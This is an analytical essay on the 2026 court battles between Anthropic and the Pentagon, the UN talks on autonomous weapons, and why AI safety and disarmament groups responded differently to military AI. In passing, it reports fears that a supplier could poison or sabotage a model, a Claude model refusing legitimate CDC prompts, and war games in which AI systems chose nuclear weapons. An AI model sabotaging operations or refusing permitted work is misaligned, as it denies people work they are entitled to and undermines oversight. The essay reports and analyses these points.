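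The older law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic answered that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government did not rebut this. A week later, Michael's next declaration omitted the warning, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same.

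The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its rules assign the risk assessment to the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth told Congress that milder measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

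Government lawyers also gave the court a narrow reading of the designation. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an update on the law firm Wiley's site, reports that they said the designation itself would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military national security system. The government would hardly have left that use open if it truly expected the models to be poisoned.

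Lin rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means, as Anthropic's defenders had said it should have done in February.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation.

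The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. The 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person", while the older law requires an adversary, so the newer one is easier to apply to an American company in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. But both courts also ruled on free speech, where the wording of the procurement laws makes no difference. Lin looked for the motive in what Trump and Hegseth had said and when, while the majority accepted that the refusal itself gave the Pentagon a sufficient reason.

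The two courts also worried about different things. Katsas raised the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. This need not contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic arranged a fix. A refusal in battle would matter just as much to an officer whether or not anyone intended it. Still, an unintended refusal is a product fault that the Pentagon can look for when it tests each model before use, which makes it hard to call it sabotage.

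Both rulings stand, so the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic under the 2018 law, but the older designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors have no effect. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold pending the Washington ruling. Anthropic said in September that it might ask the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and it is unclear whether it had done so by December.

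The September ruling makes restrictions like Anthropic's red lines riskier for any supplier that wants military work, because the majority treated the company's refusal to drop them as a legitimate ground for exclusion. Neither court decided whether the red lines were wise.

### Who supported Anthropic in court

Most of the briefs came from business, civil liberties and military circles. TechNet (2026) and other trade associations filed in Washington, and the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) also lists briefs from the Foundation for American Innovation, the American Civil Liberties Union, and former service secretaries and retired senior officers. In California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute signed the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Law360's list of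 filings also includes a union of government employees and a group of Catholic moral theologians.

The brief closest to the AI safety movement's concerns came from 38 employees of major AI companies, who signed as individuals. They argued that the government's actions would chill debate among the people best placed to understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse".

None of the twelve organisations is among the named signatories, though several lists are abbreviated. The only known human rights brief came from the four groups that took neither side and criticised the red lines as too weak. A disarmament group that joined the case on Anthropic's side would have been defending a company proud of its intelligence and planning work for the Pentagon. The legal questions also concerned speech and procurement, on which the civil liberties groups had far more experience.

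### The campaign for a negotiating mandate

A court win for Anthropic could have protected one company's right to refuse, but disarmament groups wanted a rule for armies. Their main chance in 2026 was the CCW's Review Conference, which takes place about every five years and can order negotiations.

Three years of preparatory talks among government experts ended in Geneva early on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. More than 70 states had signed joint statements that month saying they were willing to start negotiations in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

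FLI helped put pressure on the rest. On 23 September, during the UN General Assembly's annual leaders' meeting, it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments (Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines), the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former statesmen. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said the November conference "must now decide to begin negotiations". Anna Hehir, who heads FLI's work on military AI, argued that states had already agreed on a draft text by consensus and that the obvious next step was to negotiate a treaty.

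FLI was the only AI safety organisation among the sponsors, and none of the five disarmament groups was a sponsor. FLI's account mentions no other AI safety organisation, and it is unclear whether others attended or took part in the Geneva talks. On this issue FLI was doing the same diplomatic work as the disarmament groups, in a more official role than most campaigners have.

### The Review Conference

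The conference opened on 16 November. Four days earlier, Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". On the opening day, Foulkes (2026) reported in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that the United States, Russia and Israel were resisting binding controls.

By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding law on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Guardian put the number at more than 100. The CCW has 128 member countries, so the campaign's count equals roughly three-quarters of the membership. The table combines Bot Mutiny's summary with Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), which draws on Politico and NPR.

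| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Negotiate a binding treaty within a year | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama |
| Support for, or willingness to accept, a new protocol | European and NATO states including Ukraine; China; Iran |
| A text with binding and non-binding parts | France |
| An "international instrument", not a binding protocol | Germany |
| Resisted binding rules | Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey |
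| Five more years of talks on optional guidelines | United States |
| Blocked formal negotiations | Russia |

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates talked informally to get around its veto. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the Americans were at least looking for wording everyone could accept. But a treaty also needed American consent, and the United States was offering only voluntary guidelines, its position since 2023. In October the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

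The talks ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The conference told a group of experts to "elaborate", by consensus, an instrument on autonomous weapons and to report back in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, so the result could be a treaty or a set of non-binding recommendations. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the last hours for fear of leaving with nothing. Because the experts must also work by consensus, Russia or the United States can still block an agreement in 2028.

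Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, and dismissed the five years the United States had requested. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was angrier. In FLI's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he called the outcome an "empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to take the issue of autonomous weapons, which FLI calls "slaughterbots", "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He presumably meant the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations.

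States negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, but such treaties do not bind states that don't join. Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty and would be unlikely to join one on autonomous weapons. Supporters reply that armies outside a treaty still face shame and have more trouble buying parts and finding allies willing to fight alongside them.

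Three days before the conference ended, FLI had also published a statement in which prominent figures condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race" towards AI that can build itself. In February, Tegmark had praised the company for standing up to the Pentagon. FLI was campaigning on autonomous weapons and catastrophic risk in the same week, and although it approved of Anthropic's stance on the first, it still criticised the company on the second.

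Much of the AI used in the Iran war would also fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, unless states define human control strictly enough that an approval made in seconds does not qualify. The experts now have until 2028 to debate that definition, among other issues.

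## Why the two sides reacted differently: six explanations tested

If AI safety organisations said less about military AI than disarmament groups did, the difference should appear event by event. In the table, "none found" means no statement has come to light, and a question mark means the record is too incomplete to say even that. "Late" marks an objection made months afterwards, in a statement mainly about something else. "Reported" means the organisation mentioned the event without judging it. In the 2026 dispute column, "objected" refers to the Pentagon's demands or its treatment of Anthropic.

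| Organisation | OpenAI drops its ban, January 2024 | Anthropic and Palantir, November 2024 | Google drops its pledge, February 2025 | Pentagon contracts, 2025 | Anthropic dispute, February to March 2026 | AI in the Iran war, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | Late | Late | Objected | None found | None found | Objected |
| Human Rights Watch | ? | None found | Objected | None found | Objected | ? |
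| Amnesty International | ? | None found | Objected | Late | None found | Objected |
| ICRAC | ? | None found | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Article 36 | ? | None found | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Future of Life Institute | None found | None found | None found | ? | Objected | Objected |
| Center for AI Safety | Mixed | Reported | ? | Reported | Mixed | ? |
| PauseAI | Objected | None found | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 80,000 Hours | ? | None found | ? | ? | Objected (Wiblin's video) | ? |
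| MIRI, ControlAI and Encode | ? | None found | ? | ? | ? | ? |

No entry reads "supported". The people who defended the military work, such as Evan Hubinger, spoke as individuals.

Google's decision is the only event that disarmament groups clearly objected to and no safety organisation is known to have opposed. In January 2024 the reverse was true. Neither side seems to have objected promptly to the Palantir deal or the 2025 contracts, and more safety organisations than disarmament groups spoke up in the 2026 dispute. Counting only prompt objections, the five disarmament groups made six and the seven safety organisations made four, plus two mixed responses from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Nearly half the cells contain question marks, so those totals could easily change. But any explanation has to account for a smaller gap than the phrase "muted response" suggests, and for missing statements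 on both sides.

### Counting different harms

Disarmament groups judge military AI mainly by the people it kills or helps to kill now, while AI safety organisations judge it by how much it adds to the risk of a disaster that might kill everyone. A small movement that takes the risk of extinction seriously can reasonably decide that opposing a contract for analysing documents is a poor use of its time, without being indifferent to civilians. Habryka gave roughly that reason for staying away from PauseAI's protest in February 2024.

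If this difference explained the reactions, disarmament groups would object whenever a deal brought AI closer to targeting, and safety organisations only when a deal weakened a safeguard or sped up a race. PauseAI's protest fits, since its main complaint was that OpenAI had dropped a safeguard. The reactions in February 2025 also fit, because campaigners wrote about Google's weapons pledge while safety writers on LessWrong discussed Google's new framework for catastrophic risk. The Palantir deal does not fit, because it gave defence agencies access to Claude through the company that was building the Army's Maven targeting software, yet there is no known objection from a disarmament group that year.

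The explanation also assumes that military AI has little to do with catastrophic risk, and many safety people think otherwise. Like PauseAI, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) commented on OpenAI's change, in its newsletter *AISN #30* the same month. CAIS judged that OpenAI seemed "to have a good reason", because the company's work with DARPA could strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, but warned that the policy might lead to wider military partnerships like those of Palantir and Anduril.

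CAIS also argued that armies, unlike companies, actively want AI with hazardous abilities, yet the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order both exempted armies. It noted that the American declaration on military AI had dropped a line about keeping human control over nuclear weapons. Its model for cooperation between rivals was a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union settled on steps to stop their ships and planes colliding. A disarmament group could have written most of this arms control argument.

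*Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024), an individual's LessWrong post, drew the connection more bluntly two days after the Palantir announcement. It warned that "an AI military arms race" might become impossible to avert without a concerted effort to de-escalate. In December the writer added that OpenAI's partnership with Anduril had fulfilled a prediction that all three major developers would make agreements with the US military.

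People who start from catastrophic risk can therefore reach the same objection as the campaigners. The difference in harms explains the arguments each side used better than it explains who spoke and when.

### Keeping democracies ahead

Many people who worry about AI also worry about who will control it, and would prefer the United States to China. Amodei gives the fullest version of this view in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published in October 2024, weeks before the Palantir deal.

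Most of the essay describes how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty, but Amodei was less hopeful about peace. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, because it improves propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats depend on. He therefore proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure the supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and deny or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

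The coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it (the carrot). Amodei hoped that as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than to fight a superior opponent. He wrote that this strategy would need close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. A company whose chief executive believes this has an obvious reason to supply the Pentagon.

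Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), replied on LessWrong the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He distinguished an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes. He called the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) a suicide race because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and a government that loses control of the system gains nothing from the military superiority it provides. If the West scales up quickly, he argued, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety.

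Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argued that a company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, because it would want its competitors to have the plan too in case they built AGI first. But a company might keep a real plan secret for fear that the details would help its competitors build AGI sooner.

His alternative was "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Each country would allow any tool that met its safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its makers could offer numerical guarantees, as jet engine makers do when they show that an engine fails less than once in a million hours. Tegmark expected countries to adopt such standards for their own protection, as they already do for drugs and aircraft. He also expected the United States and China to press other countries to follow.

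One commenter thought the disagreement came down to whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter guessed that Amodei saw a 5% to 25% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 50% to 75% chance of lasting authoritarianism if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone who held those estimates could think the race worth its risks. Tegmark's game theory would not change that person's mind, because it assumes AGI will arrive before anyone can control it. If one side solved the control problem first, the contest would be an ordinary arms race.

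In *The Hopium Wars* Tegmark also classed the AI that armies now use as tool AI, reasoning that commanders want to keep control of it. He was attacking the race to AGI and did not object there to armies using existing models, provided the models are safe. FLI wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but its chair's argument would allow an army to analyse documents with Claude. This may partly explain why no FLI statement on the Palantir deal has been found.

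If support for the entente explained the organisations' reactions, they would welcome American military AI and worry mainly about Chinese military AI. *AI Safety Newsletter #44*, published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in November 2024, comes close to that pattern. It has several paragraphs on ChatBIT, an intelligence tool that Chinese military researchers built from Meta's Llama model and 100,000 records of military dialogue. CAIS concluded that companies should stop releasing model weights once their models have abilities that matter to armies. The newsletter mentions Anthropic's deal with Palantir only in one line of a list of links.

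But the next summer, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* criticised the Trump administration for its "zero-sum race narrative" and said that racing towards American dominance creates risks of its own. MIRI and PauseAI want development to stop altogether, which Amodei's entente strategy rules out. No known statement by any of the seven organisations endorses it.

Some people inside the movement nonetheless believe that support for racing is widespread. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, which shares a post by Tegmark dividing the community into two camps, an EA Forum user placed "the vast majority of money, power and influence" in effective altruism in the camp that wants to race to superintelligence "safely", and asked readers for counterexamples. That is one person's impression, and someone can favour a careful race without favouring Pentagon contracts.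 The entente explains Anthropic's own conduct, and probably the views of many individuals, much better than it explains the organisations.

Disarmament groups have little reason to accept the entente's starting point, because software that wrongly selects a civilian as a target does the same harm whether or not a democracy chose it. A writer in Current Affairs, an American magazine of politics and culture, rejected it for a different reason. The writer called Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic", saw the United States under Trump as an aggressor, and was frightened that Amodei wanted to give its armed forces more powerful AI.

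Amodei has since added a condition, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder, the essay's central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Critics pointed to Anthropic's Pentagon contract and its partner Palantir, which helps the US immigration agency ICE track migrants. Still, the condition allowed a supporter of the entente to oppose the Pentagon's demands a month later without changing position, as Amodei did.

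### Access to government

AI safety organisations want governments to test models, control chip exports and regulate developers, and officials are more likely to listen to people who have not recently denounced them. Hubinger defended the Palantir deal partly on the grounds that the government is important. If keeping officials' goodwill were the main reason for saying little, the organisations that lobby Washington would be the quietest about the Pentagon, and quieter still when criticism was likely to harm them.

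CAIS's behaviour partly fits this explanation. Its November 2024 newsletter opened with encouraging remarks about AI risk by people close to Donald Trump, including Tulsi Gabbard and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In July 2025 it praised the administration's AI Action Plan for including more safety measures than anyone might have expected. It noted without comment that the plan would bring AI into the armed forces.

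The same July issue, however, criticised the plan for its hostility to state laws, its partisan idea of bias and its proposals to export American AI widely. In March 2026, when the administration was angriest, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* stated that Hegseth's order to military contractors exceeded his department's authority. It also noted that the government had not imposed equivalent sanctions on any other AI company, including Chinese ones. FLI had publicly opposed the Pentagon the week before. A wish for access may have affected the tone of some statements in 2024 and 2025, but it did not keep these two organisations quiet when speaking was riskiest.

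Disarmament groups also depend on access, mainly to diplomats. On 4 March 2026 Stop Killer Robots made two statements at a CCW meeting. Anthropic's dispute would have been an obvious example, but both statements dealt only with the draft text. The coalition needs every state in the room to agree, including the United States, and may have judged that raising a current American dispute would not help.

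The search for influence had another drawback, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026). Anthropic had helped persuade officials that frontier AI is powerful enough to need the kind of controls governments place on nuclear technology. The government then used the same logic to argue that a private company should not decide how it is used. Ben Thompson had also warned Anthropic about this.

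The official record supports the argument only in part. Hegseth's January remark about "imperfect alignment" suggests that he did not take the danger very seriously. But according to CAIS, Emil Michael later justified the designation by citing the worry that someone could subvert the loyalties of Anthropic's models and cause sabotage during an operation. Safety researchers had publicised such fears for years, and the Pentagon accepted them when it wanted to exclude a supplier.

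### Money, jobs and friendships

Anthropic has close and well-documented ties to the AI safety movement, and the 2025 EA Forum essay that criticised its military work lists many of them. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested in the company's first funding round, and Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares about a year later. Tallinn also co-founded FLI. Moskovitz is the main donor to the foundation long known as Open Philanthropy, which has been one of the largest funders of AI safety work.

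The financial ties overlap with family ties and friendships. Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead that foundation for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a house with her brother Dario. According to the essay, Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI, later served on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Respected people in the movement recommended that engineers work at Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours still lists some Anthropic jobs.

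People with friends, savings or career plans tied to a company have a reason not to criticise it, and some may not notice the effect on their judgement. If such ties were the main explanation, the organisations closest to Anthropic would criticise its competitors but not Anthropic, while organisations without ties would criticise all the companies.

Wiblin's defence of Anthropic in 2026 fits this explanation, but FLI's record fits it badly. No FLI statement on Anthropic's Palantir deal has been found, but neither has one on OpenAI's new policy or Google's dropped pledge, and Tallinn's investment gave FLI no reason to spare those companies. In November 2026 FLI published the statement condemning Anthropic's "reckless race". No protest by PauseAI against the Palantir deal has been found either, though PauseAI opposes all the companies on principle.

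CAIS has a documented tie to a different company, Elon Musk's xAI, which its director, Dan Hendrycks, advised. A reader of CAIS's November 2024 newsletter complained that it had discussed Musk's role in the Trump transition without disclosing this tie. CAIS later listed xAI's Pentagon contract without comment, even though Grok had produced antisemitic messages days earlier, but it also listed the contracts of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without comment.

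The essay is an openly one-sided countercase. It relies on timing and incentives, and gives no example of anyone holding back a criticism. The ties may also be a result of agreement rather than its cause. Tallinn and Moskovitz presumably invested because they thought a safety-minded company was a good idea, and people who think that will tend to judge its contracts favourably whether or not they own shares.

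The essay also argued that Anthropic campaigns about dangers it can address at little cost to its business, such as help with bioweapons, and avoids those that would implicate its customers. The essay's main example of an avoided danger was American authoritarianism. The following February, Anthropic refused to help the American government with mass surveillance and lost its Pentagon business. The essay was right that Anthropic had kept quiet about this subject until then, but wrong to predict that the cost to its business would keep it quiet.

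### Trust in Anthropic

People in AI safety may have trusted Anthropic more than its competitors for reasons other than money. Its founders had left OpenAI over safety, and it published detailed rules for managing severe risks. Someone who believed Anthropic acted in good faith might assume it had thought carefully about its work with Palantir.

The best evidence for this is that PauseAI protested against OpenAI in February 2024 but is not known to have protested nine months later, when Anthropic took a much larger step. However, PauseAI's main complaint was that OpenAI had secretly abandoned a promise, and that did not apply to Anthropic.

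If trust in Anthropic had held safety organisations back, they should have criticised Google and xAI freely, but the evidence counts against this. No FLI statement on Google's pledge has come to light, and the objections to xAI's contract came from Senator Warren, Public Citizen and its allies, none of them AI safety organisations. CAIS treated OpenAI's change in 2024 more favourably than one would expect of an organisation that trusted only Anthropic. In a 2026 newsletter, it noted that sceptics found OpenAI's new wording on surveillance vague, but it was harsher about Anthropic's safety policy. It reported that Anthropic had dropped a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI, and called the result "a race to the bottom".

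The EA Forum essay describes a longer cycle of trust. Safety-minded donors backed DeepMind, then OpenAI when they distrusted DeepMind under Google, then Anthropic when they distrusted OpenAI. Each time, the essay says, supporters believed the founders for years and moved on once the leaders had broken their word. That may describe how individual supporters felt, and the LessWrong argument over the Palantir deal included people at every stage of this cycle. But it doesn't explain why organisations that had never relied on Anthropic said so little about Google.

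### Keeping to a remit

A simpler possibility is that organisations comment on the issues they were set up to work on. A career adviser like 80,000 Hours or a research institute like MIRI has little reason to publish an opinion on a cloud contract. If so, disarmament groups should likewise say little about catastrophic risk.

In the available evidence, the campaign groups objected to harms that people do to others with AI, and did not mention AI systems escaping their makers' control. When Google dropped its weapons pledge on the day it published a new framework for catastrophic risk, Stop Killer Robots warned about automated harm in war, policing, border control and surveillance. Amnesty International likewise based its objection on its record of documenting AI's use for mass surveillance, discrimination and control over societies. No disarmament group's comment on Anthropic's looser safety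 policy of February 2026 has come to light.

The comparison is partly fair. Nobody expects Human Rights Watch to assess safeguards against deceptive models, so it would be odd to call it a moral failure that MIRI made no statement on Google's weapons pledge. But organisations choose their remits and can change them, as Stop Killer Robots did when it added decision-support systems in 2025.

Remit also fails to explain some of the most important entries. CAIS wrote in January 2024 that reducing the risks of military AI would take additional effort, so it clearly considered the subject its concern, but it then gave the Palantir deal and the 2025 contracts one line each. FLI has worked on autonomous weapons since 2015 and had a proposal that would have applied to Google's decision. A Business Standard column on Google's reversal cited FLI's plan for national authorities to treat military AI systems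 like nuclear facilities and demand clear evidence of their safety margins, but no statement in which FLI itself applied the plan to Google's decision has come to light.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) may have been following a narrower rule. It was campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and none of the four companies' announcements in 2024 and 2025 said that the company would build such weapons. The Pentagon's demand in 2026 directly concerned them, and FLI responded within a day of Anthropic's refusal. Tegmark then connected FLI's two concerns, saying in its statement that "all AI systems should be under meaningful human control". Disarmament campaigners apply that standard to the use of force, and he extended it to all AI, and so to the loss of control that worries safety organisations.

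Stop Killer Robots does not fit this explanation well. A government had threatened a company partly for refusing to supply fully autonomous weapons, which fall squarely within the coalition's remit, yet no statement from the coalition on the dispute has come to light.

### What changed in 2026

The best test of these explanations is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, when AI safety advocates spoke up about military use. They might have changed their minds about military AI, or kept the same views and faced a new situation.

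If AI safety groups had changed their minds about military work, they would have criticised work that Anthropic had accepted for years. By early March 2026 the press had reported that American forces had used Claude to help capture Nicolás Maduro and to choose targets in Iran. CAIS covered the supply chain designation that month without taking a position on whether Claude should do military work. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford mentioned the Maduro operation as a sign of how much the Pentagon relied on Claude. He thought the Pentagon had "a legitimate principle" but a terrible strategy for enforcing it. Wiblin accepted that the Pentagon could have ended the contract. The critics mostly objected to the threat against Anthropic and to the two uses it had refused.

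The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did object to military uses in themselves, but it had wanted to ban autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Its monthly newsletter, *DoW vs. Anthropic*, led with the dispute, followed in the next line by a question about Anthropic's own safety pledge. It also covered war games in which AI systems almost always chose nuclear weapons. FLI had long held its views on both subjects, and the news brought them together.

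This time the Pentagon made an explicit demand and backed it with a threat. Earlier critics had to argue about where analysis, paperwork and prototypes might lead, but the Pentagon's terms would have allowed two uses that almost nobody in either movement defends. The threat also raised a question that safety organisations do consider part of their work: whether a government may penalise a developer for keeping a safeguard.

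Neither red line directly concerned human extinction, so safety organisations would have reacted little if the difference in harms explained their behaviour. The same is true if they were guided by a wish for access. Ties and trust explain the defence of Anthropic, but not why FLI also praised OpenAI or why CAIS criticised Anthropic's safety policy in the same newsletter. Remit explains FLI's reaction well and CAIS's reasonably well.

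Some people did move closer to the disarmament groups' demand for law. The Foundation for American Innovation's open letter, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic*, asked Congress to set a clear policy in statute on AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, with boundaries and oversight. It also asked Congress to stop officials from using such designations to discipline American companies for disagreeing with them. The signatories wanted elected representatives to decide the limits of military AI, a position that even people who want a great deal of it can hold.

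We could test whether safety organisations' opinions had changed by looking at how they treated the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. It is still unclear whether any of the seven objected when Google opened Gemini to classified networks in 2026. An objection in that case would be much better evidence of a new view than the statements about Anthropic, because nobody had threatened a company and no trusted developer was involved.

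### Saying little on purpose

A muted response can also be a considered judgement. Someone may have looked at a contract, concluded that it hardly affects the risk of catastrophe, and decided to work on something else. Several individuals gave this explanation in 2024. Hubinger argued for restraint, warning against campaigning on every misuse of AI, and CAIS explained why it found OpenAI's change acceptable. Critics may think these people were wrong, but cannot fairly say that they avoided the subject.

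A judgement of this kind should change when the facts behind it change. CAIS approved of OpenAI's change because the work was defensive cybersecurity, but warned that OpenAI might become a military contractor like Anduril. Eleven months later, OpenAI became Anduril's partner. No reassessment by CAIS has come to light, and when it included OpenAI's Pentagon contract in a list of links the following July, it did not mention its earlier warning. CAIS may have reconsidered and reached the same view, but a line in a list of links is not enough to show whether it did.

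The same doubt applies to the disarmament groups, whose lack of statements on the Palantir deal and the 2025 contracts could reflect a decision to save their effort for the treaty talks in Geneva. That guess is easier to accept for them, because they publicly demanded a treaty, and a contract between one company and one army is minor by comparison. Among the safety organisations, only FLI had a comparable campaign on military AI, and it was also for the treaty.

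The individuals in the safety movement who objected are evidence against the idea that its members had all weighed the question and found it minor. PauseAI's organisers, the LessWrong writer who warned of an arms race and the EA Forum essayist all shared the movement's central concern, catastrophic risk. Their objections show that this concern did not oblige anyone to say little, and that the organisations that said little were making a choice, whether or not they had thought about it.
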